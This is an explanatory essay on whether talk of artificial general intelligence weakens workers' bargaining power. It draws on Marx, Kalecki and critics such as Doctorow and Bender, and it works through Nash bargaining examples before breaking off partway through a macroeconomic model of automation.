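# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Tool for Labour Discipline? Automation Narratives and Workers' Bargaining Power

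## What labour discipline, bargaining power and AGI mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do most paid work about as well as people do. The companies trying to build it describe it as a source of wealth for everyone. Some of their critics argue that this promise serves employers whether or not it comes true, because workers who expect a machine to replace them ask for less pay and object to less. These critics see AGI, or talk of it, as a tool for labour discipline.

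The charge that AGI is a tool for labour discipline can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Talk of AGI might make workers more timid without anybody intending it. Employers might notice that timidity and exploit it. Or companies might promote the promise of AGI to make workers timid, which is much harder to show. All of these claims rest on ideas, much older than computing, about what employers gain when workers fear losing their jobs.

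### Labour discipline and the sack

An employer who hires somebody by the hour buys their time, but the contract can hardly settle how much effort they put in. Labour discipline is the means by which employers secure effort, obedience and modest pay demands. The part that bears on AGI is the fear of dismissal, though *The firm and its employees*, a unit of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, also lists a work ethic, responsibility towards colleagues and gratitude for a decent job among the reasons workers put in effort.

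Karl Marx, in *Capital* (1867), traced that fear to what he called the industrial reserve army, the people whom employers do not currently need. As capital accumulates, he argued, firms spend a growing share of it on machines and materials and a shrinking share on wages. In his illustration, wages fall from half of all capital to an eighth. The number of jobs may still rise, but more slowly than capital, and part of the population is always left over. Those people compete with the ones in work, who therefore put up with longer and harder hours. Employers then need fewer workers, so the reserve grows again. Even in a boom, Marx wrote, the reserve army holds the "pretensions" of the employed in check.

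Marx's example comes from English farming between 1849 and 1859. War, railways, factories and mines drew labourers off the land, and in Wiltshire the weekly wage rose from seven shillings to eight. Economists of the day expected higher wages to lead to larger families, which would make labour cheaper a generation later. Instead, farmers brought in more machinery, and the labourers were soon redundant again. Marx's account is polemical and includes little measurement, but it contains the two claims that later critics of automation rely on, that machines create a surplus of workers and that the surplus weakens those who still have jobs. The argument about AGI differs because Marx's reserve army consisted of people already out of work, whereas a promised machine has not yet displaced anyone. The critics of AGI therefore have to show that workers respond to an expected reserve army much as they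 would to a real one.

In *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), the Polish economist Michał Kalecki asked what would happen if the reserve army of the unemployed disappeared. Most economists had by then accepted that a government could bring about full employment by borrowing and spending. Profits would rise along with jobs, so Kalecki asked why big business had opposed such spending in the United States, in France and in Germany before Hitler.

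Kalecki gave three reasons why business leaders opposed full employment. They disliked government interference in employment, because as long as jobs depended on business confidence, governments had to take care not to upset it. They disliked government spending on public investment and support for ordinary people's consumption. They also disliked the effect of lasting full employment on the workplace, where "the sack" would stop working as a punishment and workers would grow more self-assured and go on strike. Kalecki did not expect this to cost employers much money, since higher wages were more likely to raise prices than to reduce profits, but he argued that business leaders valued "discipline in the factories" and political stability above profits. Big business did accept full employment in Nazi Germany, he thought, because the suppression of trade unions and the concentration camp had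 replaced unemployment as the means of discipline.

This is limited evidence of motive, because Kalecki inferred it from conduct and spoke of "class instinct" where a stricter historian would want letters and minutes. His other two reasons could also account for much of the same opposition. The point about employers' interests still holds. If employers value obedience for its own sake, they can gain from workers' fear of a machine even when the machine would cost more than it saved.

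The more workers would lose by being dismissed, the more they fear it. *Rediscovering Kalecki*, in The Political Quarterly, summarises Kalecki's point that dismissal matters little if another job is easy to find. The employment rent, or cost of job loss, is the difference between what a job is worth to someone and what they would have without it, and for many people it is large. CORE Econ reports a study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan of experienced workers who lost their jobs in mass lay-offs in Pennsylvania in 1982. Mass lay-offs are a useful test because they affect good and bad workers alike. These workers had earned about $50,000 a year in 1979, in 2014 dollars. Those who found new work within three months earned about $35,000, and four years later they were still earning $13,300 a year less than similar workers whose firms had kept them on. Jobs were hard to find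 in Pennsylvania in 1982, but a study of Connecticut between 1993 and 2004 gave similar estimates.

### Bargaining power, outside options and voice

In an ordinary pay negotiation, the cost of job loss affects wages. CORE Econ gives the example of Maria, who earns $12 an hour for a 35-hour week. The effort of the job costs her the equivalent of $2 an hour, so over three years the job is worth 35 × 156 × $10, or $54,600, to her. If she left, she would expect 44 weeks without work, which she values at $6 an hour, and then 112 weeks in other jobs worth $9 an hour after effort. The total, $44,520, is her outside option, meaning the value of her next best alternative if she and her employer fail to agree. The difference of $10,080 is her employment rent, which the employer can take away by dismissing her.

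Now suppose that Maria asks for a rise. Spread over the same three years, her outside option is worth about $8.15 an hour. With the $2 for effort added, she is better off staying at any wage above roughly $10.15. Suppose also that the employer's outside option, finding and training a replacement, would cost it the equivalent of $14 an hour. Any wage between $10.15 and $14 then leaves both sides better off than parting. Bargaining power is a side's ability to push the settlement towards the end of that range that favours it. Formal models of bargaining and effort refine this calculation but use the same components.

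Suppose Maria then reads that software will soon do her kind of work, and she comes to expect a job search of 88 weeks instead of 44. Her outside option falls to $39,900, and she would now accept any wage above about $9.31 an hour. She stands to lose $14,700 instead of $10,080, although no vacancy has closed and her employer has bought no software. The employer may not know she is worried, in which case it can't deliberately take advantage of her weaker position, but she may still decide on her own not to ask for more this year.

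Workers can be wrong about what they could earn elsewhere. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared German workers' estimates with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10 per cent if they moved to their outside option expected a change of only 1 per cent, and people in low-paying firms underestimated wages elsewhere. Workers who were told what similar workers earned revised their beliefs and changed their plans for job search and pay negotiation. Information alone can therefore change what people intend to ask for. However, this information was true and concerned other employers' wages, and an alarming forecast about machines may work differently. An intention to negotiate also may not change what a worker is paid.

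The economists Bowles and Chen point out that because the outcome of bargaining depends on what each side would fall back on, both gain by improving their own alternative or worsening the other's, even if the effort leaves less to share. An employer who persuades staff that soon nobody else will need them has worsened their alternative with a few remarks in a meeting. Unions respond to the same incentive with strike funds.

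Over longer periods, workers' share of income does seem to fall as the cost of losing a job rises. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, measured bargaining power in the United States from 1960 to 2016 by the income a worker would lose in a year through unemployment, and found that labour's share of national income was lower when that loss was higher. The long-run relation held under several specifications, but the short-run one weakened once they allowed for fiscal and monetary policy. They traced the rising cost of job loss to a single index that combines deindustrialisation, globalisation, finance, corporate power and technology, so their results don't show how much of the rise is due to machines, or whether talk about machines contributed to it.

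Workers contest more than pay. Maria may also want to object to a new rota, an unsafe practice or a program that scores her calls. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Among workers, voice means the ability to object and to influence decisions, alone or through a union.

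Hirschman thought that exit reduces voice, because people who leave relieve the pressure that would otherwise produce complaints. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that nobody has to choose between the two, and an employee can indeed file a grievance and apply for other jobs on the same day. On Hirschman's account, if workers who fear automation see no way out, they should speak up more. Yet they also have the most to lose from dismissal, and a complaint is easier to ignore without a credible threat to leave. Which effect is stronger is unclear in theory. Much depends on whether the worker complains alone or with colleagues whom the employer cannot dismiss all at once.

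### AGI as a claim about employees

Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice among them matters more here than in most technical discussions. The best-known is in the charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" means that no person has to steer the system through the task. "Economically valuable work" is, in practice, work that somebody pays for, which excludes raising one's own children. Most people who are paid to work are employees. A forecast that AGI in this sense is ten years away is therefore a forecast about the employer's outside option in negotiations like Maria's. It implies that in ten years employers will have a system that does most of what they now pay staff to do, and does it better.

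The charter's definition of AGI is an incomplete forecast, because a system may outperform people and still cost more than they do, and the law, customers or habit may keep people in the job anyway. The charter also doesn't state a wish to replace employees. It commits the company to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and to avoiding uses that concentrate power unduly. Even if those commitments are sincere, the standard for success is still the work that people now do for a living.

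OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses the term for systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that a machine could meet without replacing any workers. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) mixed the two senses, quoting the line about economically valuable work and then explaining that the company wanted machines smarter than people. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not repeat the charter's definition. He wrote instead about empowering individuals and the danger of a few companies holding power, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as a turn from the future towards the present.

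The charter's definition of AGI, with a small change, is the useful one for questions about labour. AGI here means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work *about as well as* people, since an employer looking for a substitute does not need a superior one. How close present systems are to this is a separate question, and workers may respond to the promise of AGI before anyone has answered it.

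### Automation, the threat of it, and the story about it

A job is automated when a machine does the work and the employer no longer pays a person for it. Payroll data capture this only imperfectly. A job could be automated when a suitable machine exists, or people believe one soon will, and the employer might use it. An automation threat is that possibility when it is present in a negotiation, whether someone mentions it or both sides merely understand it. An automation narrative is a public account of what machines will soon do to jobs, such as a chief executive's promise, a bank's forecast or a union's warning. Such accounts can include jobs that no existing machine can do, or overlook jobs that are about to vanish.

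Marx's farmers illustrate the difference. The Wiltshire labourers faced automation once the machinery was in the fields. If a farmer had only pointed to a neighbour's machine when his men asked for the extra shilling, that would have been an automation threat. A newspaper article predicting the end of farm labour would have been an automation narrative, and a labourer who read it might have accepted seven shillings without the farmer saying anything.

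Suppose a freelance translator charges ten cents a word. A software company announces a product that it claims will translate contracts as well as she does. Within a month she is working for eight cents a word, though none of her clients has used the product. Several different things could have lowered her pay without anyone automating her job.

A client may have brought up the announcement and asked for a discount, which is plainly a threat. The translator may have cut her rate unprompted because she expected the request. Other translators may have panicked and underbid her. Clients may have put off work until they could try the product, which would have reduced demand for a while. Or rates may have been falling all year, and people wrongly blamed the announcement. It also matters whether the product was on sale. If clients could have bought it that month and it did what the company claimed,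 their outside option had improved even though they never used it. If the company had only announced it, only people's beliefs had changed.

Jäger and colleagues found that information can change what workers plan to ask for. This makes the unprompted cut believable, but it does not show that this is what happened to her. Showing that would require her correspondence with clients, the rates of translators in languages the product did not cover, and the trend before the announcement.

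If the announcement did cause the fall, the most accurate label is an automation threat that grew out of an automation narrative. It counts as labour discipline in a loose sense, because a client who stops sending a freelancer work can do her much the same harm as a boss who sacks an employee. Nobody needed to intend harm, as the software company wanted to sell software and the clients wanted cheaper contracts. Even if the product turns out to be poor, she will still have to persuade each client individually to go back to ten cents.

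## The argument that the promise of AGI disciplines workers

Although nobody in the translator's story set out to cut her rate, several critics of the AI industry believe that some people in the wider economy knowingly benefit from this kind of fear. The idea predates the current AI boom. In her essay *The Automation Charade* (2018), the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor argued that employers have long told workers they are replaceable, and that robots let them repeat the threat while blaming technology for it. She also argued that people still did much of the work that companies presented as automated, out of customers' sight and often for little pay, which she called "fauxtomation".

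In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, a Google engineer announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Dwayne Monroe, a cloud architect and Marxist critic of technology, responded in The Nation with *The Real Reason to Be Nervous About AI*, which asked who gains from exaggerated claims about thinking machines. His example was radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because he was confident that software now read scans better than people did. American radiologists are expensive and in demand, and employers used to respond to such shortages by offering workers more. Monroe argued that if owners could fill the gap with a machine instead, the radiologists' skill would lose value and the owners would have more power over the remaining staff. He concluded that owners like the idea of automated radiology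 "regardless of existing capabilities", and he thought the most important outcome of AI was "a demoralized population".

Monroe gave no example of a hospital using Hinton's forecast in a pay negotiation. His example even slightly weakens his argument, since by his own account radiologists were still expensive and in high demand six years after Hinton, one of the best-known people in the field, made the forecast.

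His article nevertheless contains, in compressed form, an argument that other critics have since developed. It has four premises:

1. An employer's option to replace workers lowers their pay and weakens their voice even if the employer never uses it.
2. Employers and AI companies convey to workers that employers have this option or soon will.
3. Workers believe it and yield, so that they ask for less and object to less.
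4. Employers and AI companies make the promise of AGI, or keep it up, because it has this effect.

None of the critics sets the argument out in this order, and most of them assert only part of it.

### Which critics assert which premise

Rob Horning, an essayist on media and technology, comes closest to stating premise 1 outright. In *'AI' and the quest to redefine workers' autonomy*, Horning (2023) argues that software that imitates human work can discipline employees without replacing them. He called such software "a standing reserve army of would-be scabs", or strike-breakers, ready to do the job worse and more cheaply. Managers can also use it as a standard for judging how people do the work.

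Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, describes a reserve army that still consists of people, as Marx's did. In *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* (2025), a column on his blog Pluralistic, he wrote that the workers a firm dismisses when it automates become a threat to those it keeps, because any of them might take their jobs. In *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy* (2026), he added that bosses hope AI will rid them of skilled people who tell them that their ideas are dangerous, illegal or unworkable, and he likened the imagined replacements to slaves. Meanwhile, he wrote, the employees who survive the lay-offs know how many others need their jobs, so they don't dare complain about their pay or about having no time to go to the toilet.

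Horning's mechanism and Doctorow's would affect a negotiation like Maria's differently. In Horning's account, software reduces what it would cost her employer to do without her. In Doctorow's, dismissed colleagues lengthen her search for another job, which can happen only after lay-offs. A study that found survivors of lay-offs to be timid would therefore support Doctorow but leave open premise 1, which concerns an option that employers have not used.

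Doctorow's most detailed example comes from Noam Scheiber's reporting on Amazon's programmers for the New York Times. By Doctorow's account, managers raised quotas to a level that nobody could reach without AI, rather than ordering programmers to use it, and people who used to write code now raced to find mistakes in machine-written code. Doctorow calls a person who assists a machine a reverse centaur, as opposed to a centaur, whom a machine assists. The term gave his book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) its title. He thinks technology companies pampered programmers because their skills were scarce, and he expects the companies to treat them like warehouse staff as soon as they can. The Amazon case is good evidence that programmers' work can get worse while they keep their jobs, but it is weaker evidence that the promise of AGI disciplines workers, because Amazon's programmers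 were already working with AI.

For premise 2, the critics point to public statements by executives and officials. The sociologist Natalia Luka wrote *Weaponizing AGI* (2025) a week after Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate up to half of all white-collar jobs within one to five years. Luka accepted that copy editors, translators and call-centre staff were already losing work to AI. But she argued that talk of AGI helped disguise decisions made for other reasons and gave governments an excuse to put off protecting workers from the AI already in use.

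One of her cases was the US government, which had laid off nearly 60,000 employees and offered buyouts to another 76,000. Thomas Shedd, an official in charge of government technology, described the shrinking workforce as a huge opportunity for automation. Yet Russell Vought, who had been President Trump's budget director, had said that he wanted to put federal staff "in trauma" and to leave the environmental regulator without the money to make rules. Her other case was the software company Salesforce. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had stopped hiring engineers because AI agents could work alongside the existing ones. Activist investors had been pressing Salesforce for higher profit margins for years.

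These examples show employers using AGI talk as an excuse rather than as a threat. An excuse is meant for voters, customers or shareholders, and Luka did not claim that the remaining engineers at Salesforce asked for less afterwards. Still, engineers also read the news, and they may take a statement addressed to shareholders as a warning.

Other critics claim that employers aim the message at workers directly. In *How Robot Drive-Thrus Scare And Exploit Fast Food Workers* (2024), the sociologist Antonio Casilli called the automation narrative "a capitalist scare tactic". The historian Jason Resnikoff, in Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024), argued that employers have long used technology, or "even the mere idea of technology", to turn fairly good jobs into bad ones. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the journalist Brian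 Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI disrupted, describes bosses using new technology as leverage. These workers are the most likely to have met such leverage, so his interviews can't show how common it is.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna concentrate on the sales pitch to employers. Hanna told the journalist Sarah Jaffe, in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, that the industry offers AI as a solution to the high cost of labour, since software doesn't get tired, needs no breaks and has no union. Bender expects companies to dismiss people in fairly stable jobs, find that the system does not work, and then rehire the same people as gig workers without benefits or move the work abroad. Hanna predicted in an interview with GeekWire that AI would probably leave people with their jobs but make those jobs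 "shittier".

Bender and Hanna's best example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. According to Publishers Weekly's review of their book, *The AI Con*, film studios planned to pay screenwriters a lower rate for "rewriting" scripts produced by AI, even when the changes were so extensive that the writers had in effect written new scripts. The plan did not require any writer to lose a job or the AI's draft to be any good, because the draft's existence was enough to move the writer's work into a lower-paid category. However, the studios would have had to use AI to generate at least a bad first draft, so the plan falls somewhere between threatening automation and carrying it out.

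Jaffe, rather than Bender or Hanna, made the claim in premise 3, writing in her introduction that hype serves to scare workers into compliance. The newsletter writer Anne Lutz Fernandez gives the fullest version in *AI is Already Disempowering Workers Through Hype*, which opens with the sentence "CEOs want you to know your job isn't safe" and describes how executives' forecasts affect the workplace. She argued that frightened workers accept less and are less likely to report harassment, and that the advice to learn AI skills before one's colleagues do sets workers against each other when they might have organised together.

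Fernandez's evidence that workers yield is a MarketWatch survey. Almost two-thirds of respondents said they would take a pay cut to stay employed during mass lay-offs, 53 per cent would take on extra duties for no extra pay, and 37 per cent would accept a demotion. But respondents were imagining mass lay-offs, which are a much more definite danger than a chief executive's prediction about software. Their answers were also hypothetical, and some of them might have refused when the time came.

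Fear need not make workers obedient. Hanna told KQED that AI hype works through the fear of missing out, both among managers who expect competitors to overtake them and among workers who expect colleagues to. A worker with that fear may start using an AI tool without ever considering whether to ask for less.

Critics agree least on premise 4. Monroe asserted it, calling the industry's promises a propaganda campaign. Doctorow made it conditional in the column on Amazon's programmers, writing that "if the purpose of automation is to discipline labor", regardless of quality, then AI is the perfect tool. He also argued that automation has always been partly about weakening workers, but that claim is about why firms install machines and leaves open why anyone promises AGI.

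In *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) write that a cynic could explain frightening talk about AI as marketing, because a product that might destroy humanity must be very powerful. Such talk also makes it easy to brush aside present harms, such as threats to the livelihoods of artists and dockers. They think this suspicion is justified, but that it does not explain why the stories resonate with people who have nothing to sell. They find a clue in the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Following the science fiction author Ted Chiang, who said that most fears of AI are fears of how capitalism will use technology against us, they conclude that billionaires and union members must fear different things.

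If Blix and Glimmer are right, workers' fear comes from depending on a wage, and no campaign is needed to create it. That makes premise 3 more plausible and premise 4 less necessary. They do attribute a purpose to employers' use of AI, but not to their talk about AGI. In a later passage, reproduced in Working Library's *Why We Fear AI*, they wrote that the pursuit of productivity is bound up with the aims of automating supervision and reducing wages.

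### Effect, use and purpose

The four premises can support a conclusion about *effect* (the promise of AGI makes workers more timid), *use* (employers exploit that timidity) or *purpose* (companies promise AGI to make workers more timid).

Evidence for one of these conclusions doesn't automatically support the others. The translator who cut her own rate shows effect without use. A manager who mentions AGI in a pay meeting and gets laughed at has tried to use it without any effect. To establish an effect, a researcher would compare the pay or behaviour of workers who believe the promise with that of similar workers who don't. Establishing use would require evidence of what employers told their staff and when, while establishing purpose would require evidence of the speakers' reasons.

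A company can deliberately stoke fear of replacement without aiming to discipline workers, as the start-up Artisan did with its "Stop Hiring Humans" billboards. IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* reports that the founder, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, chose the theme because he expected people's fear of replacement to provoke a reaction. Artisan spent less than $50,000 on placements in Manhattan and claimed hundreds of millions of online impressions from them. The billboards may have made some passers-by more cautious at work, but Artisan did not employ them and had nothing to gain from their caution. It wanted attention for its product. The billboards therefore fit premise 2 but do not support premise 4.

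### Displacement and monitoring

The discipline argument often appears alongside the argument that AI will take people's jobs. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, warned that corporations were turning AI and automation into "a new kind of workforce". In that argument, workers lose because machines do the work. The discipline argument concerns people who still have jobs, and it could be true even if no employer ever bought a machine. Displacement should reduce the number of people an employer pays, whereas discipline could leave that number unchanged and reduce pay rises, grievances and strikes.

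Several critics argue that the promise of AGI disciplines workers, but reject the argument that AI will displace them. Monroe, Doctorow, Bender and Hanna all maintain that AI can't do most of the jobs its sellers say it can. Newer models have weakened that claim, especially in programming. The discipline argument doesn't depend on it, though, because employers can threaten workers more effectively with AI that can do their jobs.

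The other argument is that AI lets employers watch their staff more closely. Horning's example, from Karen Levy's book *Data Driven*, is long-haul lorry drivers in the United States. The federal government required devices that record driving hours, to enforce the legal limits. Trucking companies used the opportunity to install systems that collect far more data, so that a manager can challenge a driver's account of a delay while it is happening. Doctorow reports that Amazon has systems to flag delivery drivers whose mouths are open at the wheel, because the company doesn't allow them to sing.

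Monitoring also disciplines workers, but it does so by making an employer more likely to catch a driver breaking a rule. The promise of a driverless lorry instead makes dismissal worse, because a dismissed driver would expect fewer jobs to apply for. A driver who stops singing in front of a camera is therefore not evidence that the promise of AGI disciplines workers. The two can reinforce each other, as Horning pointed out. Monitoring records a job as a series of measurable steps, which makes the job look easier to automate.

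### The rival view

Many people who follow the industry would explain the same facts without assuming a plan to discipline workers. They would say that AI companies talk about AGI to raise money or because they expect to build it, and that workers have little bargaining power for largely unrelated reasons.

Doctorow himself supplies much of the evidence that the talk is for investors. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog a passage in which Doctorow describes AI companies promising their backers that an AI will be able to do your job, and that your boss will dismiss you, keep half of your salary and give the AI company the other half. When Amazon laid off 14,000 people in October 2025, Doctorow argued in *When AI prophecy fails* (2025) that the lay-offs were a marketing strategy. Amazon had spent enormous sums on AI, he reasoned, so it had to persuade other employers that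 they too could replace staff, even if its own operations suffered. In both passages the promise is about workers but is aimed at bosses and investors, and any timidity among workers is a by-product. *The AI Con by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, a review of Bender and Hanna's book published by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), similarly argues that the hype targets investors, managers and elected officials, and that reconciling everyone else to insecure work would be an added benefit for those promoting it.

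If AI companies promise AGI to attract investors, the promise can still discipline workers, and managers can even use it for that purpose by repeating to staff what a salesman told the board. But the investor explanation makes it harder to show that companies make the promise in order to discipline workers. If they would make the same promise to investors even if no worker could hear it, then frightening workers is not why they make it.

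Some forecasters may believe what they say. Luka quoted Amodei as warning that the public, politicians and legislators were not "fully aware" of what was coming. Someone who wanted to keep workers quiet would have little reason to alert the people who could tax or regulate his company. Doctorow regards warnings about catastrophic AI as part of the hype, but a reader who had just taken a course on AI safety disputed this in *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026). Sincere forecasts can still weaken workers' bargaining position, because Maria would lower her expectations just as much after an honest prediction as after a cynical one.

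*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, is hostile to AI's critics but also complains of "AI washing", in which businesses blame AI for job cuts that had other causes. It says that firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic attributed lay-offs to AI before it had affected their operations, which created overblown fear about jobs. The most likely motive is embarrassment, since a chief executive would rather announce a technological breakthrough than admit to a hiring mistake.

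Another challenge comes from allies of the labour movement. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, the economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argued that excessive employer power, not technology, caused rising inequality and weak wage growth in the United States, and that blaming technology conveniently diverts attention from it. Wages for the typical American worker have grown very slowly since 1979. According to the report, they would have grown even more slowly, or perhaps fallen, without the productivity that technology brought, but workers' loss of bargaining power more than cancelled out the gain.

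Bivens and Zipperer's argument casts doubt on premise 3 as a general rule. Workers who already lack protection may well give in when they hear that their jobs will be automated, but workers with a strong union could respond to the same forecast by demanding a share of the savings. If so, the forecast worsens a weakness that has other causes, and its effect should be largest where workers already had the least power.

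## How an unused threat to automate can lower wages

Bivens and Zipperer's argument implied that a forecast of automation hurts the weakest workers most. Whether it does depends on how a threat affects wages. The most common version of bargaining theory supports premise 1, that even an unused option to replace workers lowers their pay. A slightly different version supports it only when the employer would prefer the machine to the worker.

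### Splitting the surplus

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who can both gain from a deal but disagree about how to share the gain. His solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured from what that side would have without a deal. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the theory that developed from it.

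In a simple example, a worker produces 100 a day for a firm. If the two fail to agree on a wage, the worker has 40 a day from other sources and the firm has nothing. At a wage of w, the worker gains w − 40 and the firm gains 100 − w. The agreed wage maximises the product of these gains, (w − 40)(100 − w), which equals 140w − w² − 4,000. This is largest where 140 − 2w = 0, so the wage is 70. Each side gains 30, half of the 60 they create by working together.

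Now suppose the firm could buy a machine that would earn it 30 a day after costs. The firm gains only 70 − w from hiring the worker, because it could earn 30 without the worker. The product (w − 40)(70 − w) is largest at a wage of 55. The worker loses 15 a day even though the firm does not buy the machine. The firm has no reason to buy it, since it earns 45 a day by employing the worker at 55 and would earn only 30 with the machine. Horning's strike-breaking software, which does the job worse than a person, would lower pay in the same way.

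If nobody has tried the machine yet and the worker thinks it has an even chance of working, its expected value to the firm is 15 and the worker settles at 62.5. An employer who privately knew the machine was useless would have good reason to keep quiet. But Nash's solution assumes that both sides' alternatives are known, so it doesn't strictly cover this case, and a worker who suspected the employer was hiding this might hold out for more.

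The two sides need not have equal weight. If the worker gets a share β of the surplus and the machine is worth m to the firm, the wage is

w = 40 + β(60 − m).

Each extra unit of value in the machine therefore lowers the wage by β. With a share of three-quarters, the worker earns 85 without the machine and 62.5 with it, a loss of 22.5. With a share of one quarter, the wage falls only from 55 to 47.5. On this formula, workers with more bargaining power lose more because they receive a larger share of the gains that the machine reduces. Bivens and Zipperer's argument implied the opposite, and the wage evidence is mixed. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) found a larger effect in American labour markets with more union members. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, however, Byambasuren (2025) found that exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine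 workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker.

### When the machine makes no difference

Nash's formula does not explain why the two sides settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two reasons, impatience and the fear that talks will break down. In its models, the sides take turns making offers until one accepts. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution in both cases, but what counts as the alternative to a deal depends on the reason for settling.

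If the two sides settle because they are impatient, the relevant alternative is what each receives during the negotiations, and their relative patience determines how they split the surplus. A worker who is twice as impatient as the employer, perhaps because the rent is due, gets a third of the surplus instead of half. In the example, the wage is then 60 instead of 70.

An option to leave permanently works differently. Suppose the worker's 40 is income during the dispute, such as strike pay and casual work, and the firm can use the machine only by ending negotiations with the worker. At a wage of 70 the firm already gets 30, so its threat to leave for a machine worth 30 is empty and the wage stays at 70. If the machine is worth 45, the firm would rather leave than accept 30, so the worker has to let it have 45 and the wage falls to 55. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives the general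 rule that an outside option is irrelevant unless it exceeds what its owner would get from the bargain, in which case the owner gets exactly the value of the option.

The same machine therefore produces quite different wages:

| Daily value of the machine to the firm | Wage if that value is the firm's fallback in Nash's formula | Wage if the firm gets that value only by walking away |
|---|---|---|
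| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 | 62.5 | 70 |
| 30 | 55 | 70 |
| 45 | 47.5 | 55 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |

The two columns agree when the machine is worthless and again at 60, where it is as good a deal for the firm as the worker could ever be. Above 60, the firm replaces the worker. In the last column, raising the machine's value from zero has no effect on the wage at first, but then each extra unit of value lowers the wage by a full unit. If that column is right, a mediocre machine doesn't lower wages, and critics who say that AI can't do most jobs undermine their own claim that the threat of it does. Monroe's remark that owners like automated radiology whatever it can do would then describe what owners hope for, but not what happens to radiologists' pay.

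The objection also applies to workers' beliefs about other jobs. The news about software reduced the lowest wage Maria would accept, but if she was already earning well above that and had no plan to leave, her gloomier outlook gives her employer no advantage in bargaining. Bowles and Chen's point that each side gains by worsening the other's alternative holds only where that alternative was affecting the deal.

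Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the rule that outside options don't matter unless a bargainer would actually go elsewhere. Its predictions did well compared with those of the conventional method, which puts outside options into Nash's formula as fallbacks. This counts against premise 1 in its simplest form, but the experiment tested a general theory of bargaining, and a worker facing a rumoured machine knows far less about the other side's options than the theory assumes.

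### Which version fits a workplace

The strength of the threat depends largely on whether the machine can work during a dispute. Suppose that call-centre staff go on strike and a chatbot answers the phones badly, earning the firm 30 a day instead of nothing. The wage then falls to 55, even if the firm would never keep the chatbot once the staff returned. For strikes, the 1989 survey recommends defining each side's fallback as what it receives while the strike lasts. A poor machine can therefore be a powerful threat if the firm can switch it on quickly.

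A machine that takes a year to install is closer to an outside option, because it can't cover for the worker in the meantime and the employer has to give up the worker to get it. It may still have a partial effect on the wage if some outside event could end the talks, such as a parent company closing the department and handing its work to software. If the monthly risk of that event equals the employer's monthly discount rate, the machine counts for half its value, and a machine worth 30 lowers the wage to 62.5.

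An employee who asks for a rise on her own usually keeps working at the old wage while she waits for an answer, so a machine that could cover for strikers doesn't help the employer unless she stops work or threatens to.

A bluff is a threat that the employer would not want to carry out. Suppose the machine is worth only 20 to the employer, who threatens to install it unless the worker accepts 55. If the worker refuses, the employer can get 20 by installing the machine or 30 by paying the worker 70, so it pays 70. Binmore and his co-authors describe such threats as "mere bombast", which the other side can dismiss. But to dismiss this one, the worker must know that the machine is worth 20. A worker who believes it is worth 45 will accept 55, and few employees have seen their firm's estimates for software.

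The employer must also be unable to end the talks too abruptly. The theory usually assumes face-to-face bargaining, in which nobody can leave without hearing a reply, so there is always a last chance to save the deal. The economist Avner Shaked studied markets where one side can make an offer by telephone and hang up if the other refuses. In those markets, the theory does not settle whether a "final" offer is credible. Binmore and his co-authors warned that small changes of this kind can alter the result.

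An employer can also make it harder for itself to back down. In a model by the economist Vincent Crawford, bargainers commit themselves without knowing how hard it will be to back down, and some talks end in a deadlock that neither side wanted. A chief executive who has promised shareholders that AI will shrink the payroll may be in that position. The promise makes the threat more believable to staff, but it also makes the company more likely to replace people even when doing so loses money.

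### An economy in which empty jobs can be automated

These examples concern one worker and one firm. Leduc and Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built the threat into a model of the whole American economy in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024). In the model, unemployed people look for jobs and firms look for workers.

Each quarter, a firm with a job that it failed to fill finds out what it would cost to automate it. The cost, x, is random. Let A be the value to the firm of an automated position and V the value of an unfilled vacancy. The firm automates if the cost is no more than the difference between them:

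x ≤ A − V.

The probability of automation, p, is the chance that the cost falls below this threshold. If it does, the firm withdraws the vacancy for good; otherwise, it keeps looking for a worker.

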